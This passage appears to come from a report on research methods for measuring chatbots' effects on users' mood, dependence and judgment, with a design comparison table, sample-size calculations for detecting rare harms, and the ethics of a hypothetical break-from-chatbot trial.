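No design is best for every question about chatbots. The table describes typical studies, and a very large or unusually long study could do better than the table suggests.

| | Retrospective survey | Experience sampling | Longitudinal study | Randomised trial | Usage logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | What do users think the chatbot did? | How do people feel before and after they chat? | Who gets better or worse over time? | What difference does the chatbot make on average? | What did the user and the chatbot write, and when? |
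| Recall error | High | Low | Depends on the period asked about | Low if it asks about the present | None |
| Causal strength | Weak | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Strong | Weak |
| Duration | One sitting | A week or two | Months or years | Minutes to weeks | As long as the records last |
| Reach for rare harms | Good for finding cases, poor for rates | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good, if the harm shows in the text |
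| Main remaining fault | Users can't see the counterfactual | People skip their worst moments | Other events in users' lives | Short, and outcomes are mostly questionnaires | Nothing about life outside the chat |

A trial that measures people only at the end can miss how harm develops. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who seem to drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. A researcher would have to check on users repeatedly to see this drift.

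The best design for studying mood combines random assignment, phone prompts, and a follow-up some months later to detect slow losses such as fading friendships.

A study of dependence should randomly assign some users to take a break from the chatbot, to find out what they lose without it. Logs can then show who goes back to it, and friends can say what a user has been neglecting. The user's own account of trying to stop is also useful.

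Prompting users to report on their own judgment helps little, since people can't feel their judgment getting worse. A better design randomises which chatbot people consult, asks about the decision without mentioning the chatbot, and includes some questions with correct answers. Logs show what the chatbot told them.

### How many people does a study need?

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d SD units, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, a study needs about

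n = 16 / d²

people in each group. For a difference of 0.2 SD, that is 16 / 0.04 = 400. For 0.05 SD, it is 16 / 0.0025 = 6,400. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* puts the first figure at 393 using a slightly more exact formula. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

Measuring people beforehand reduces the number of participants needed. If their earlier scores correlate at .7 with their later ones, adjusting for the earlier scores cuts that number roughly in half.

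Rare harms need a different calculation. If a chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 1,000, the chance that a study of n users includes at least one case is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which reaches 95% at about 3,000 users. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons of the same arithmetic in reverse. If none of n patients has a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. So if nobody had come to serious harm among the 981 people in the OpenAI–MIT trial, a rate of about 1 in 330 would still have been possible.

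A single case also doesn't show that the chatbot caused the harm. If the harm happened to 1 in 1,000 people without the chatbot and 2 in 1,000 with it, a trial would need about 23,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### One study that combines the designs

Suppose a university recruits 1,000 adults who, like Ruth, already talk to a chatbot about personal matters.

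1. For a week, each participant answers seven phone prompts a day about mood and company. She also describes a real disagreement, rates how far she was in the right, shares her chat logs, and names a friend or relative who agrees to answer questions.
2. Chance assigns 500 people to stop using chatbots for four weeks and 500 to carry on.
3. In the fourth week, everyone answers another burst of prompts and rates the disagreement again. The friend reports how often the two of them have met and how irritable the participant has been, without being told which group she is in.
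4. Six months later there is a third burst, and the logs show who went back to the chatbot and how much they use it.

If a fifth of the participants drop out, 400 remain in each group, enough to detect an effect of 0.2 SD. The comparison shows how four weeks without a chatbot affects habitual users, but not how their earlier years of use affected them.

Zhao and colleagues paid people $40 a week to give up AI. Paying both groups that much for four weeks would cost $160 per person and prevent extra money from improving the mood of only one group. With another 50 cents for each of 147 prompts and $20 for the friend, the study would cost about $250,000, excluding staff and software. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would take 16 times as many people and cost about $4 million. Equal pay also gives people less reason to stick to the break, and if someone switches to a different app, that use won't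 appear in the logs they shared.

Some of the people who lose privacy never agreed to take part. Ruth's logs would contain her sister's side of the quarrel, at least as Ruth told it. Software on the participants' own devices could count types of message and send the researchers only the totals, but then nobody could check the text for its mistakes. Naming a friend may also reveal a habit the participant has kept secret. People ashamed of their chatbots would probably refuse, and they may be among those researchers most want to study.

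The break could hurt someone who has nobody else to talk to at night, so participants would need to be free to end it at any time and have a clinician they could call. The logs are a harder problem, because a message about suicide might go unread for weeks if researchers analyse them only at the end. Having someone read them every day and step in is plainly the better choice, even though it changes what the study measures.

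An ethics committee would probably also require the researchers to exclude anyone with a history of psychosis or a recent suicidal crisis. The trial would then provide little evidence about the people in the 185 accounts, which would still have to come from medical records, chat logs and what they and their families choose to report.
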